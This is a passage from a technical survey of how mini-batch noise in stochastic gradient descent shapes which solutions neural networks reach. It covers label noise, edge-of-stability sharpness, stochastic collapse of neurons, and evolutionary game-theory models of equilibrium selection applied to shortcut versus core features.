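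Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved where this drift leads. If the errors are +σ or −σ, training approaches a point where the gradient of a penalised loss is close to zero. For small learning rates, this loss is approximately

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(\theta).$$

The last factor is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. When the model fits the data exactly under squared error, the trace equals the average squared length of the examples' tangent features. With larger learning rates, the penalty puts more weight on the largest eigenvalues.

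A test of the theory used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two solutions that fit all the training data but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch GD and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and its test accuracy was 48%. Training with random label flips raised the first to the accuracy that ordinary SGD reached from a random start, and the second to within one percentage point of it.

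Damian and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD would have stayed at both starting points. This is consistent with the fast escapes that Wu and colleagues observed, because SGD doesn't move from an exact fit, but if the solution is unstable, any small displacement from it grows.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, showed that the form of the noise can matter more than its size. In their model, each coefficient is the square of a weight, and only a few inputs determine the target. From a large starting scale, SGD with label noise provably finds these inputs, while GD without noise overfits. Adding Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction didn't help, and in their simulation it eventually made the weights diverge. Label noise works because its effect on each weight is proportional to the weight itself, which favours small weights. (Mini-batch noise can have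 a similar effect, called stochastic collapse, in which it switches off parts of a network.)

In a test on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph dataset with a hundred classes, adding label noise to large-batch training improved accuracy by around 15 percentage points, about as much as using small batches did. Adding Gaussian noise improved it by around two points.

But these theorems don't carry over directly to mini-batch noise. Damian and colleagues give an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles for ever, so it can't be minimising any fixed penalised loss. Also, HaoChen and colleagues show a bias towards sparse solutions, which may or may not use the core feature, as the diagonal network examples showed.

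### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that, under full-batch GD, the sharpness usually rises during training to about 2/η, the limit of stability, and then stays near it while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Under SGD, the sharpness levels off at a lower value, and smaller batches lower it further.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified the quantity that reaches 2/η under SGD. Batch sharpness is the average curvature that SGD meets along its own steps. Write *L*_B for the loss on a random batch and *H*_B for its Hessian. Then

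$$\text{batch sharpness}=\frac{\mathbb E\left[\nabla L_B^{\top}H_B\nabla L_B\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\|\nabla L_B\|^2\right]},$$

where 𝔼 is the average over batches. In the earlier example, the solution with curvatures 0 and 2 has a sharpness of 1 but a batch sharpness of 2, because SGD moves only when it draws the steep example. At a learning rate of 1.2 the limit is 1.67, which lies between the two, so GD can stay and SGD can't.

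Andreyev and Beneventano trained several image networks with squared error and found that batch sharpness settled around 2/η for all batch sizes. They also compared SGD with GD plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples kept the sharpness below 2/η, as SGD did, but adding Gaussian noise didn't, whether the noise was equal in all directions or matched the size of SGD's noise for each weight. Gaussian noise affects only the gradient, while a mini-batch also changes the curvature from step to step.

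Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness settles lower. Near the limit, the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, and large oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Let α be the rate at which training would otherwise increase the sharpness, and β the strength of this restoring effect. The sharpness stays constant on average when the mean squared oscillation is 2α/β. Under SGD, noise supplies part of the oscillation, so less of it has to come from instability. The sharpness therefore settles below 2/η by approximately

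$$\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction.

The experiments used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. In a network with two hidden layers, the sharpness settled at 207.8 under GD, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the kind designed for images, it was about 202 under GD and 131 with batches of 50. How much batch size affects sharpness therefore depends on the network.

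Exactly how the gap depends on batch size is unsettled. The noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so the formula predicts that the gap is too, if α and β stay fixed. Liao and colleagues measured a somewhat faster decrease, roughly as *B*^−1.27, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across their networks. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, also trains at such an edge.

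### Matching SGD without noise

If the benefits of noise come from stability and a gradient penalty, full-batch training with the right adjustments should also provide them. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added the changes one after another:

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
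|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same basic settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

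The first full-batch run took far fewer steps than SGD, so its low accuracy reflects short training as well as the lack of noise. Training for longer and limiting the length of the gradient to keep training stable closed most of the gap. Adding the penalty from Smith and colleagues' modified loss, computed on fixed blocks of images, closed the rest. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has the bias that the penalty introduces.

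These runs still used random crops and reflections of the images. To remove all randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the whole enlarged dataset at every step. This gave 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

This is strong evidence that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require gradient noise. It doesn't show that plain GD and SGD reach equivalent solutions, because the full-batch method needed an explicit penalty that imitates a bias of SGD. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that two networks use the same features, since the main results are for ordinary validation images, on which a shortcut would still work.

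### Which solutions this favours when there is a shortcut

None of these studies measured how stability, gradient penalties or label noise affect reliance on a shortcut. Andreyev and Beneventano leave the effect on learned features as a question for future work. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) comes closer, but it studies a method designed to find flat solutions, not ordinary mini-batch noise. Any link between these effects and shortcuts is therefore inferred from theory, and some simple cases suggest more reliance on shortcuts while others suggest less.

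Mini-batch noise may discourage shortcut learning by making it harder to memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose a network relies on the shortcut and memorises one such minority example through a direction in weight space that affects no other example. Let *K* be the curvature of that example's loss in this direction. When the example is in a batch of *B*, its weight in the average is 1/*B*, so the step multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − η*K*/*B*. Other batches leave the distance unchanged. Training can therefore stay at this solution only if *K* is at most 2*B*/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 640 for batches of 32 and 95,900 for a full batch the size of the Waterbirds training set. The lower limit for small batches could push the network towards a core feature that fits the minority examples without such high curvature.

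The gradient penalty could help in a similar way. While the network relies on the shortcut and gets the minority examples wrong, their gradients are very different from the rest, so Γ is large. Learning the core feature would reduce Γ, but so would memorising those examples, and at an exact fit the penalty no longer differs between the two.

The opposite case uses the two species of waterbird from the diagonal-network example, both photographed on water. If the network goes by the background, both images depend on the same weights, and each has curvature 2 in the same direction. If it goes by the species' markings, each image depends on its own weights, so in each of two directions the curvatures are 2 and 0. With a learning rate of 1.2, one step multiplies the average squared distance from each solution as follows:

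| Feature used | GD | SGD, batches of one |
|---|---|---|
| Background (shortcut) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Markings (core) | 0.04 | 1.48 |

GD can stay at the core solution but not at the shortcut solution, while SGD can't stay at either. The large step alone makes the shortcut solution unstable, so the only effect of the noise is to make the core solution unstable too. Label noise with a small learning rate wouldn't favour either solution, since the trace of the Hessian is 2 at both.

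## How noise can switch off parts of a network

Mini-batch noise can drive training away from some solutions, but it can also hold training at points where the full-data loss could still fall. The penalties in the modified loss don't explain this second effect. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that at such points some neurons may have shut down or become copies of each other, which makes the network effectively smaller.

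### Regions that training can't leave

An invariant set is a region of weight space that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, the batch size or the order of the examples. One example is the region where a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. With most common activation functions, which map zero to zero, this neuron outputs zero on every example. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to that output, and the gradient for its incoming weights and bias is proportional to its outgoing weights. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the neuron stays off.

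The parameter settings in which two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights also form an invariant set. The two neurons receive the same gradient from every batch, so they stay identical and act as one neuron. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets in which one neuron's weights and bias are zero, and 4,950 in which two neurons match.

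These sets come from symmetries in the network's design. For example, swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin (2023) proved in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that every such mirror-like symmetry creates a set that neither GD nor SGD can leave. Random starting weights lie outside all these sets, so the two methods differ only if noise affects whether training moves towards them.

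### When noise pulls a weight to zero

Take a single weight *w* for which zero is an invariant set. Suppose the average gradient makes the weight grow by a fraction *m* per step. The noise has to disappear at zero, so near zero its typical size is proportional to the weight, say *s* times *w*. One step is then

$$w_{t+1}=(1+m+s\,z_t)\,w_t,$$

where *z* is random with mean zero and variance one. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum. Since log(1 + *x*) is approximately *x* − *x*²/2, the logarithm of the weight changes on average by about

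$$m-\frac{s^2}{2}$$

per step, if *m* is small. With *m* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1 the drift is +0.015, and the weight grows. With *s* = 0.3 it is −0.025, and the weight vanishes.

To see why, suppose the noise is a coin toss. With *s* = 0.3, each step multiplies the weight by either 1.32 or 0.72, so one step of each leaves it at 95% of its previous value. After 200 steps, the weight in a typical run is about 0.6% of its starting value. The average over all runs, however, has grown more than fiftyfold, because the weight becomes very large in a few of them. GD has no noise, so it multiplies the weight by 1.02 at every step.

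The learning rate and batch size enter through *m* and *s*. As before, let the loss on example *i* near zero be ½*a*ᵢ*w*², but now let some of the curvatures *a*ᵢ be negative. Write −*g* for their average and *V* for their variance. If *g* is positive, the full-data loss has a peak at zero, and GD moves away from it. For SGD with learning rate η and batches of *B*, *m* = η*g* and *s*² = η²*V*/*B*, so the weight vanishes when

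$$\frac{\eta}{B}>\frac{2g}{V}.$$

Cutting the batch size from 288 to 32 would raise *s* from 0.1 to 0.3. Doubling the learning rate brings the weight as close to this threshold as halving the batch size does.

Chen and colleagues proved the condition for a continuous-time model of SGD. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave the exact condition for discrete steps: the weight vanishes if and only if the average of log|1 − η*a*| is negative, where η is the learning rate and *a* is the average curvature of a random batch. If the learning rate is very large, this average becomes positive again, because the steps overshoot zero by more than the weight's size. Chen and colleagues saw the same limit in a simulation where two neurons merged faster as the learning rate rose, but no longer merged above a critical value.

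A real neuron has many weights, which makes collapse harder. If the noise is equally strong in *k* independent directions, the logarithm of the distance from the invariant set drifts at *m* + (*k* − 2)*s*²/2. With two directions the noise has no net effect on this drift, and with more it pushes the weights away from the set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, find the same two-direction limit and conclude that, with more directions, the weights must be trapped by the average gradient or by weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Real gradient noise is not equally strong in all directions, so whether noise alone can shut down a whole neuron depends on the network and the data.

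### Evidence from trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image networks. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for a million steps at 0.02. They compared the weights of every pair of neurons within a layer. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and nearly identical outgoing weights. Other layers showed little clustering.

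To measure the effect of the learning rate, they counted the independent neurons in each layer. They left out neurons whose weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer, and counted neurons as one if their weights differed by less than 10%. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as if training had discarded the extra capacity.

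Raising the learning rate strengthens weight decay as well as noise, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, and the momentum makes the effective learning rate about ten times the nominal one. Over 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of about 150. At a learning rate of 0.1, the factor would be more than 10²⁰. Weight decay shrinks differences between neurons in the same way.

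Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate is a better test because it doesn't change weight decay. In this test, the number of independent neurons changed in complex ways instead of falling steadily as batches got smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because batches were drawn without repeats and the images were randomly altered. Adding label noise, also with weight decay held constant, did reduce the number, but wrong labels weaken the average gradient as well as adding noise.

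Other experiments give clearer evidence that noise matters. Ziyin found that SGD with a large learning rate produced sparse solutions in a diagonal linear network without any weight decay. Removing the model's symmetry eliminated the sparsity. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) studied dead neurons, which output zero on every training example. In small networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, the noisy part of the SGD gradient alone killed about as many neurons as ordinary SGD, while Gaussian noise killed far fewer. A dead neuron receives no gradient and so no SGD noise, but Gaussian noise keeps moving its weights and can revive it. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both killed more neurons.

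### Why a smaller network can be more accurate

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of collapse with a linear "teacher" network that generates data for a "student" network to learn. The teacher had 64 inputs and 64 outputs but only eight independent patterns connecting them, with strengths from 0.5 to 1. The student could learn up to 64 patterns. Its 1,024 training examples contained random errors, so some of the weaker patterns in the data were noise.

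Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, the noise and the starting weights, the student learns each pattern separately. Let σ be a pattern's strength in the training data and ζ² the variance of the noise added to the labels during training. The pattern collapses to zero if

$$\sigma<\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2},$$

which is the one-dimensional condition again, with σ as the growth rate. The student trained for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 and another 10,000 at 0.3. The lower learning rate also lowers the threshold tenfold, so some collapsed patterns can grow again. The strong ones recover first, and the weak ones, which are mostly noise, may not have time. Averaged over 256 runs, students trained with more noise had lower test loss. Smaller batches had the same benefit when there was no added label noise.

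Deep networks behaved as this account predicts. Chen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet lowering the rate later gave higher final accuracy and left fewer independent neurons. But noise early in training does not always have a lasting effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which convolutional networks and transformers reached the same solution whether they switched from high to low noise or trained with low noise throughout.

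### Which feature would collapse

Collapse helps the student because the false patterns are weaker than the true ones, but a shortcut is a false pattern that may be strong. Chen and colleagues did not study shortcuts. Their condition depends only on how strongly and consistently the training data support a part of the network, so it seems that noise could remove a core subnetwork (the neurons and connections that compute the core feature) as well as a shortcut one.

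This inference assumes that the two features have separate neurons, as Li and colleagues also assume in their game model. Qiu and colleagues also found this separation in a four-layer network, where core neurons took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below. If neurons mix the two features, collapse would weaken both.

A small calculation shows how the outcome could go either way. Take a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, equal and close to zero, that responds to a single feature. Suppose that an SGD step on one example multiplies both weights by 1.3 if the feature agrees with the label and by 0.7 if it doesn't. GD uses the average of these factors, while a typical SGD run follows the average of their logarithms:

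| What the neuron detects | Agreement with the label | Growth per step, GD | Typical growth per step, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole core feature | 100% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| The shortcut | 90% | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| One small part of the core feature | 55% | 1.03 | 0.98 |

All three neurons grow under GD, but SGD switches off the neuron that detects a small part of the core feature and keeps the shortcut neuron. Noise therefore favours the shortcut if the network has to assemble the core feature from many such parts, but if one neuron can detect the whole core feature, noise slows the shortcut slightly and doesn't affect the core feature. SGD switches off the 55% neuron only when the steps are very noisy. With batches of two, that neuron would still grow, though slowly.

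Gradient starvation does not make this kind of collapse more likely. In the logistic example, learning the shortcut shrinks the core feature's average gradient and the mean square of its per-example gradients by the same factor, so the balance between growth and noise hardly changes. But weight decay does not shrink with the gradient, so it could remove a core neuron whose gradient has become very weak.

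Small experiments confirm that collapse can remove something useful. Ziyin and colleagues fitted a single neuron to 100 noisy points. The loss had two minima, and the one that captured the true relationship for small inputs did better on new data. When they started at this minimum and raised the learning rate, SGD left it and settled at zero, which was slightly worse. SGD also went to zero from the other minimum, but in that case zero was clearly better.

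In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that SGD can fail to separate two neurons when a new task needs them to be different. In their network of two ReLU neurons, the first task makes the neurons point in almost the same direction, and the second requires them to point in opposite directions. Only inputs that activate just one of the neurons push them apart, and the share of such inputs is δ/π, where δ is the angle between the neurons. This angle shrinks exponentially during the first task, so these inputs soon become extremely rare. All other inputs tend to pull the neurons closer together.

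After 400,000 steps on the first task, full-gradient training separated the neurons in roughly 34,000 steps. Four SGD runs with batches of 16, starting from the same weights, stayed stuck because they never drew an input that could separate the neurons. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after long enough training on the first task, SGD very probably stays stuck for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks. Larger batches make escape more likely. A network that has first learned a shortcut might have the same difficulty learning a core feature, but in this model the neurons come together because of weight decay.

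The closest experiment with actual shortcuts points the other way. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on core features and kept more of their accuracy when neurons were removed. We would expect this if collapse mainly removed shortcut neurons, but Barsbey and colleagues propose a different cause. They suggest that confident mistakes on minority examples produce large gradients, which disrupt the shortcut subnetwork. That mechanism depends on the average gradient of the minority examples as well as on noise. Also, showing that neurons can be removed with little loss of accuracy doesn't explain why the network no longer needs them.

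## How evolutionary game theory predicts which of two stable outcomes lasts

Li and colleagues claim that GD favours shortcut features and SGD favours core features. Their claim draws on economic theory from the 1990s, which they apply to training examples. Economists studied which of two stable conventions a population will follow in the long run if its members copy whatever works best and occasionally make mistakes. The answer can depend on how the members meet.

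### A game with two equilibria

Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate on a project or play it safe by working alone. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If only one cooperates, that person gets nothing. Anyone who works alone gets 3, whatever the other person does.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 |

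A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. When both cooperate, switching lowers a player's payoff from 5 to 3, and when both play safe, switching lowers it from 3 to 0.

Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant because it gives both players more than the other equilibrium does. But playing safe is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric two-strategy game means it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such an opponent, cooperation earns 2.5 on average and playing safe earns 3. Cooperation earns more only if the other player cooperates with probability above 60%.

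In general, let a cooperator earn *a* against another cooperator and *b* against a safe player, and let a safe player earn *c* and *d* against the same two opponents. The game has this structure when

$$a>c,\qquad d>b,\qquad a>d,\qquad a+b<c+d.$$

The first two conditions create the two equilibria, the third makes cooperation payoff-dominant, and the last makes playing safe risk-dominant.

### Counting mistakes

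Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population that plays such a game repeatedly. In each round, every player meets every other player, and more players adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff. Each player then has a small, independent probability ε of switching strategy by mistake, which the paper calls a mutation.

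In a simplified model with ten players, everyone switches at once to the better-paid strategy. If *k* of them cooperate, each cooperator meets *k* − 1 other cooperators among nine opponents and earns 5(*k* − 1)/9 on average. Cooperators therefore average 2.78 when there are six of them and 3.33 when there are seven, while safe players always earn 3. Without mistakes, a population that starts with seven or more cooperators ends up cooperating, and one that starts with six or fewer ends up playing safe.

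Mistakes remove this dependence on the starting point. Any number of players can make a mistake in the same round, so the population can get from any state to any other. A random process with this property and finitely many states has exactly one long-run distribution, so the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value wherever it starts. As the mistake probability ε goes to zero, this distribution concentrates on a few states. Stochastically stable states are those that keep a positive probability in this limit.

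To find that state, count the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Four of the ten players must slip in the same round to end universal cooperation. There are 210 ways to choose four players, so for small ε the probability is about 210ε⁴. Ending universal safe play takes seven mistakes, with a probability of about 120ε⁷. In the long run, the population must move as often in one direction as in the other, which gives

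$$\frac{\text{time spent cooperating}}{\text{time spent playing safe}}\approx\frac{120\,\varepsilon^7}{210\,\varepsilon^4}=\frac47\,\varepsilon^3.$$

This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so the only stochastically stable state is the one in which everyone plays safe. With a mistake rate of 1%, the population cooperates in fewer than one round in a million.

The same count explains why the risk-dominant strategy wins in other games of this kind. In a large population, cooperation pays better once the share of cooperators exceeds

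$$p^*=\frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

A population playing safe switches to cooperation only if a share *p** of its members make mistakes, while a cooperating population switches to safe play only if a share 1 − *p** do. Safe play is therefore harder to leave if *p** is more than one half, which is equivalent to *a* + *b* < *c* + *d*. The size of the reward for mutual cooperation affects which outcome lasts only through this condition. If the reward rose from 5 to 5.9, almost twice the safe payoff, a large population would still end up playing safe.

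The result assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both states. If players in a cooperative population made mistakes with probability ε² instead of ε, four simultaneous mistakes would have a probability proportional to ε⁸. They would be rarer than seven simultaneous mistakes in the safe population, which have a probability proportional to ε⁷, so cooperation would last instead.

### When players meet at random

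*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changed how the players meet. In the simplest version of the model, each player meets just one random opponent per round. Players then compare the average payoffs the two strategies actually earned in those meetings, so luck affects which strategy they copy.

Suppose all ten players play safe and one cooperates by mistake. The cooperator meets a safe player and earns nothing. If two cooperate by mistake, they have a one-in-nine chance of meeting each other. Both then earn 5 while everyone else earns 3, so the whole population switches to cooperation.

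Leaving cooperation takes three mistakes. Safe players lower the cooperators' average payoff most when each safe player meets a cooperator. With two safe players, six of the eight cooperators still meet each other, so the cooperators' average is at least 3.75. With three safe players, the average can fall to 20/7, or about 2.86, which is less than 3. Leaving safe play takes only two mistakes, so cooperation is now the stochastically stable state.

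With only ten players, it is possible to work out every combination of mistakes and meetings exactly. The population then cooperates for this share of rounds in the long run:

| Mistake rate | Everyone meets everyone | One random meeting each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% | 49% |
| 1% | less than 0.0001% | 87% |
| 0.1% | less than 0.0001% | 98% |

Luck helps cooperation more than safe play because, when almost everyone plays safe, one lucky meeting between two cooperators determines their strategy's average payoff. When almost everyone cooperates, a few bad meetings barely change the cooperators' average. With *n* players and the payoffs above, two mistakes can end safe play however large the population is, but ending cooperation takes more than 2*n*/7 mistakes.

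The theorem covers symmetric two-strategy coordination games in which players respond to the average payoffs from a finite number of random meetings. It also requires a large enough population and a mistake rate that goes to zero while the population size stays fixed. Miękisz outlines the proof in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. Some fixed number *k* of cooperators can take over the population if the random meetings favor them. In a large enough population, however, *k* safe players always earn less than the cooperators, no matter who meets whom. The population therefore needs at most *k* mistakes to leave safe play, but at least *k* + 1 to leave cooperation.

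"Large enough" can be a demanding condition. Miękisz proves that playing safe is stochastically stable whenever

$$n<\frac{2a-b-c}{a-c}.$$

If playing safe paid 4.8 in the example instead of 3, this bound would be 26. In a population of 24, a single safe player would earn 4.8. One of the 23 cooperators would meet that player and earn nothing, which would lower the cooperators' average to 4.78. One mistake would then be enough to end cooperation, while ending safe play would still take two. (Another theorem in the same paper says that cooperation wins for every population size if all players revise at once. Its proof needs leaving cooperation to take more than two mistakes, so it doesn't cover this case.)

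### Which kind of rare event matters

The theorem also depends on letting mistakes become rare before the population becomes large. Miękisz shows that if players revise one at a time and the mistake rate stays fixed and low, a sufficiently large population plays the safe strategy almost all the time. Good and bad luck average out in a population that large, so the payoffs come close to those in the model where everyone meets everyone.

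More meetings between revisions have a similar effect. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) explain in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* that the theorem holds for any finite number of rounds of random meetings. With infinitely many rounds, however, every player would face the true mix of strategies, and playing safe would win.

In the ten-player example, two cooperators must meet each other in more than 60% of the rounds to earn more than 3 on average. The chance of this falls from one in nine with a single round to about one in 1,440 with five rounds and about one in 54,000 with ten. It never reaches zero, so if mistakes become rare enough, two mistakes and enough meetings between the cooperators are still more likely than the mistakes needed to leave cooperation. At a fixed mistake rate, though, enough rounds make those meetings so unlikely that playing safe is again the outcome that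 lasts. Ellison and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends on how small the mistake rate is compared with the randomness left in the meetings.

Simulations also suggest that frequent interaction makes players less likely to coordinate on the payoff-dominant strategy. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations of 20 to 60 players arranged in a circle. The players copied the most successful player they could observe and made mistakes at rates between 1% and 10%. Coordination on the payoff-dominant strategy became less common when players had more potential partners or met a larger share of them in each round, and more common when they could observe more players' results. The rules for breaking ties and choosing who could change strategy made little difference, although such details sometimes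 matter in the theorems.

### The waiting-time objection

A stochastically stable state describes where a population ends up eventually, but getting there may take far too long to matter in practice. Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A population that starts in the other equilibrium will usually still be there after any realistic length of time.

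In the original model, with a mistake rate of 1% and a population that starts out cooperating, ten players take about 500,000 rounds on average to switch to playing safe, because four of them must make a mistake in the same round. With 100 players, the switch takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is about 10⁵² rounds. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) points out that the waiting time grows exponentially with the population when mistakes are rare enough.

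The wait can be much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players are in a circle, and each chooses the best response to what their two neighbours did in the last round. A player with one cooperating neighbour and one safe neighbour plays safe, because the expected payoff is 3 from playing safe and 2.5 from cooperating. If two adjacent players switch to playing safe by mistake, both therefore keep playing safe, and the players on either side of them switch too. Safe play then spreads by one player in each direction per round. With a mistake rate of 1%, some adjacent pair switches by mistake about once every hundred rounds, and safe play takes 49 more rounds to reach everyone.

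Cooperation doesn't spread as easily through a safe population. A group of cooperators loses the player at each end in every round, because those players have a safe neighbour. In this circular model, local interaction therefore helps the population reach the risk-dominant strategy sooner. Ellison found that evolutionary forces matter more when players interact with only a few neighbours, and Kreindler and Young add that the waiting time in this model has a limit that doesn't depend on population size.

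However, this result depends on how players revise their strategies. In the circle simulations by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, where players copied successful strategies instead of responding to their neighbours' last choices, having fewer partners favoured the payoff-dominant strategy.

More frequent mistakes can also shorten the wait, even without local interaction. Kreindler and Young studied a large, fully mixed population whose members are less likely to make a mistake when it would lower their payoff more. For each game, they found a critical noise level below which the waiting time grows exponentially with the population and above which it stays bounded. It stays bounded because the average dynamics of a very large population then lead to a single resting point from any start. If a player has about a 5% chance of trying the risk-dominant strategy when everyone else plays the old one,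 most players typically adopt it within 20 to 50 periods, with each player revising once per period on average. Because mistakes continue at this noise level, a few players will usually still be using the old strategy.

Random meetings shorten the wait for the payoff-dominant strategy instead. Robson and Vega-Redondo describe convergence in their model as relatively fast. If the ten players all start by playing safe and make mistakes 1% of the time, they take about 860 billion rounds on average to switch to cooperation when everyone meets everyone, but only about 2,000 when each player has one random meeting per round.

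If mistakes are rare enough that two in a round are already unusual, the probability of switching to cooperation in that round is approximately

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}=\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The first factor is the number of possible pairs of players, and the last is the chance that a given pair meets. At a very low mistake rate, a larger population therefore switches sooner. But this holds only while *n*ε, the average number of mistakes per round, is small. With 1,000 players and a mistake rate of 1%, about ten players cooperate by mistake in a typical round. For ten cooperators to earn more than 3 on average, at least eight must meet other cooperators, and each has less than a 1% chance of doing so.

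## Training examples as players in a game

Li and colleagues apply these results to neural networks by treating the training examples as players. The two conventions are learning from the core feature and learning from the shortcut. Under GD, every example contributes to every step, much as every player meets every other player in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Under SGD, an example shares each step with only a few others, as in the random meetings of Robson and Vega-Redondo. If the comparison holds, GD should select the risk-dominant strategy and SGD the payoff-dominant one. Li and colleagues' claim therefore requires the shortcut strategy to be risk-dominant and the core strategy to be payoff-dominant, which depends on how their model defines strategies and payoffs.

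### Two subnetworks and two strategies

The model assumes that every hidden neuron serves either the core feature or the shortcut, but not both. The core subnetwork consists of the connections among core neurons and between those neurons and the input and output. The shortcut subnetwork is defined the same way, and connections between core and shortcut neurons belong to neither subnetwork. Each subnetwork also has some connections that fit noise, meaning the incidental details of individual images. Without these connections, a shortcut subnetwork trained on Colored MNIST would give every red image the same output and could not fit the exceptions.

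An example's strategy is its tangent feature. In a real network, the weights and the input determine this gradient, so no actual choice is made. But tangent features change during training, and Li and colleagues model this change as a switch between two fixed options, one that mainly trains the core subnetwork and one that mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork. They assume the two options are orthogonal, have equal length and keep the same angle to the direction of training throughout.

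Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the directions in which training moves the core and shortcut subnetworks. For an example with label +1, the two strategies are

$$\text{core}=\frac{V_1-gV_2}{\sqrt{1+g^2}},\qquad \text{shortcut}=\frac{gV_1+V_2}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

For label −1, the signs are reversed. The number *g*, which the paper writes as γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much each strategy interferes with the other subnetwork. Training the core subnetwork helps examples that follow the shortcut strategy, but training the shortcut subnetwork hurts examples that follow the core strategy.

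### The payoff matrix

An example's payoff at each step is the decrease in its own loss, or zero if the example is not in the batch. Li and colleagues use squared error, so an example whose output is *r* below its label has a loss of ½*r*². If a step raises the output by a small amount δ, the loss falls by about *r*δ, which is the remaining error multiplied by the change in output.

The model calculates the remaining error from the sum of all past training. If *w*₁ is the accumulated training of the core subnetwork and *w*₂ is that of the shortcut subnetwork, both scaled to the units of the output, then an example with label +1 has output *w*₁ − *gw*₂ under the core strategy and *w*₂ + *gw*₁ under the shortcut strategy. These formulas hold only if the network's outputs start near zero, the connections between the subnetworks have little effect in the long run, and an example that switches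 strategy takes on the output of those that followed the new strategy all along.

Subtracting each output from 1 gives the remaining error. A step that trains the core subnetwork changes the two outputs in the proportion 1 to *g*, and a step that trains the shortcut subnetwork changes them in the proportion −*g* to 1. Leaving out a common factor, the payoffs are

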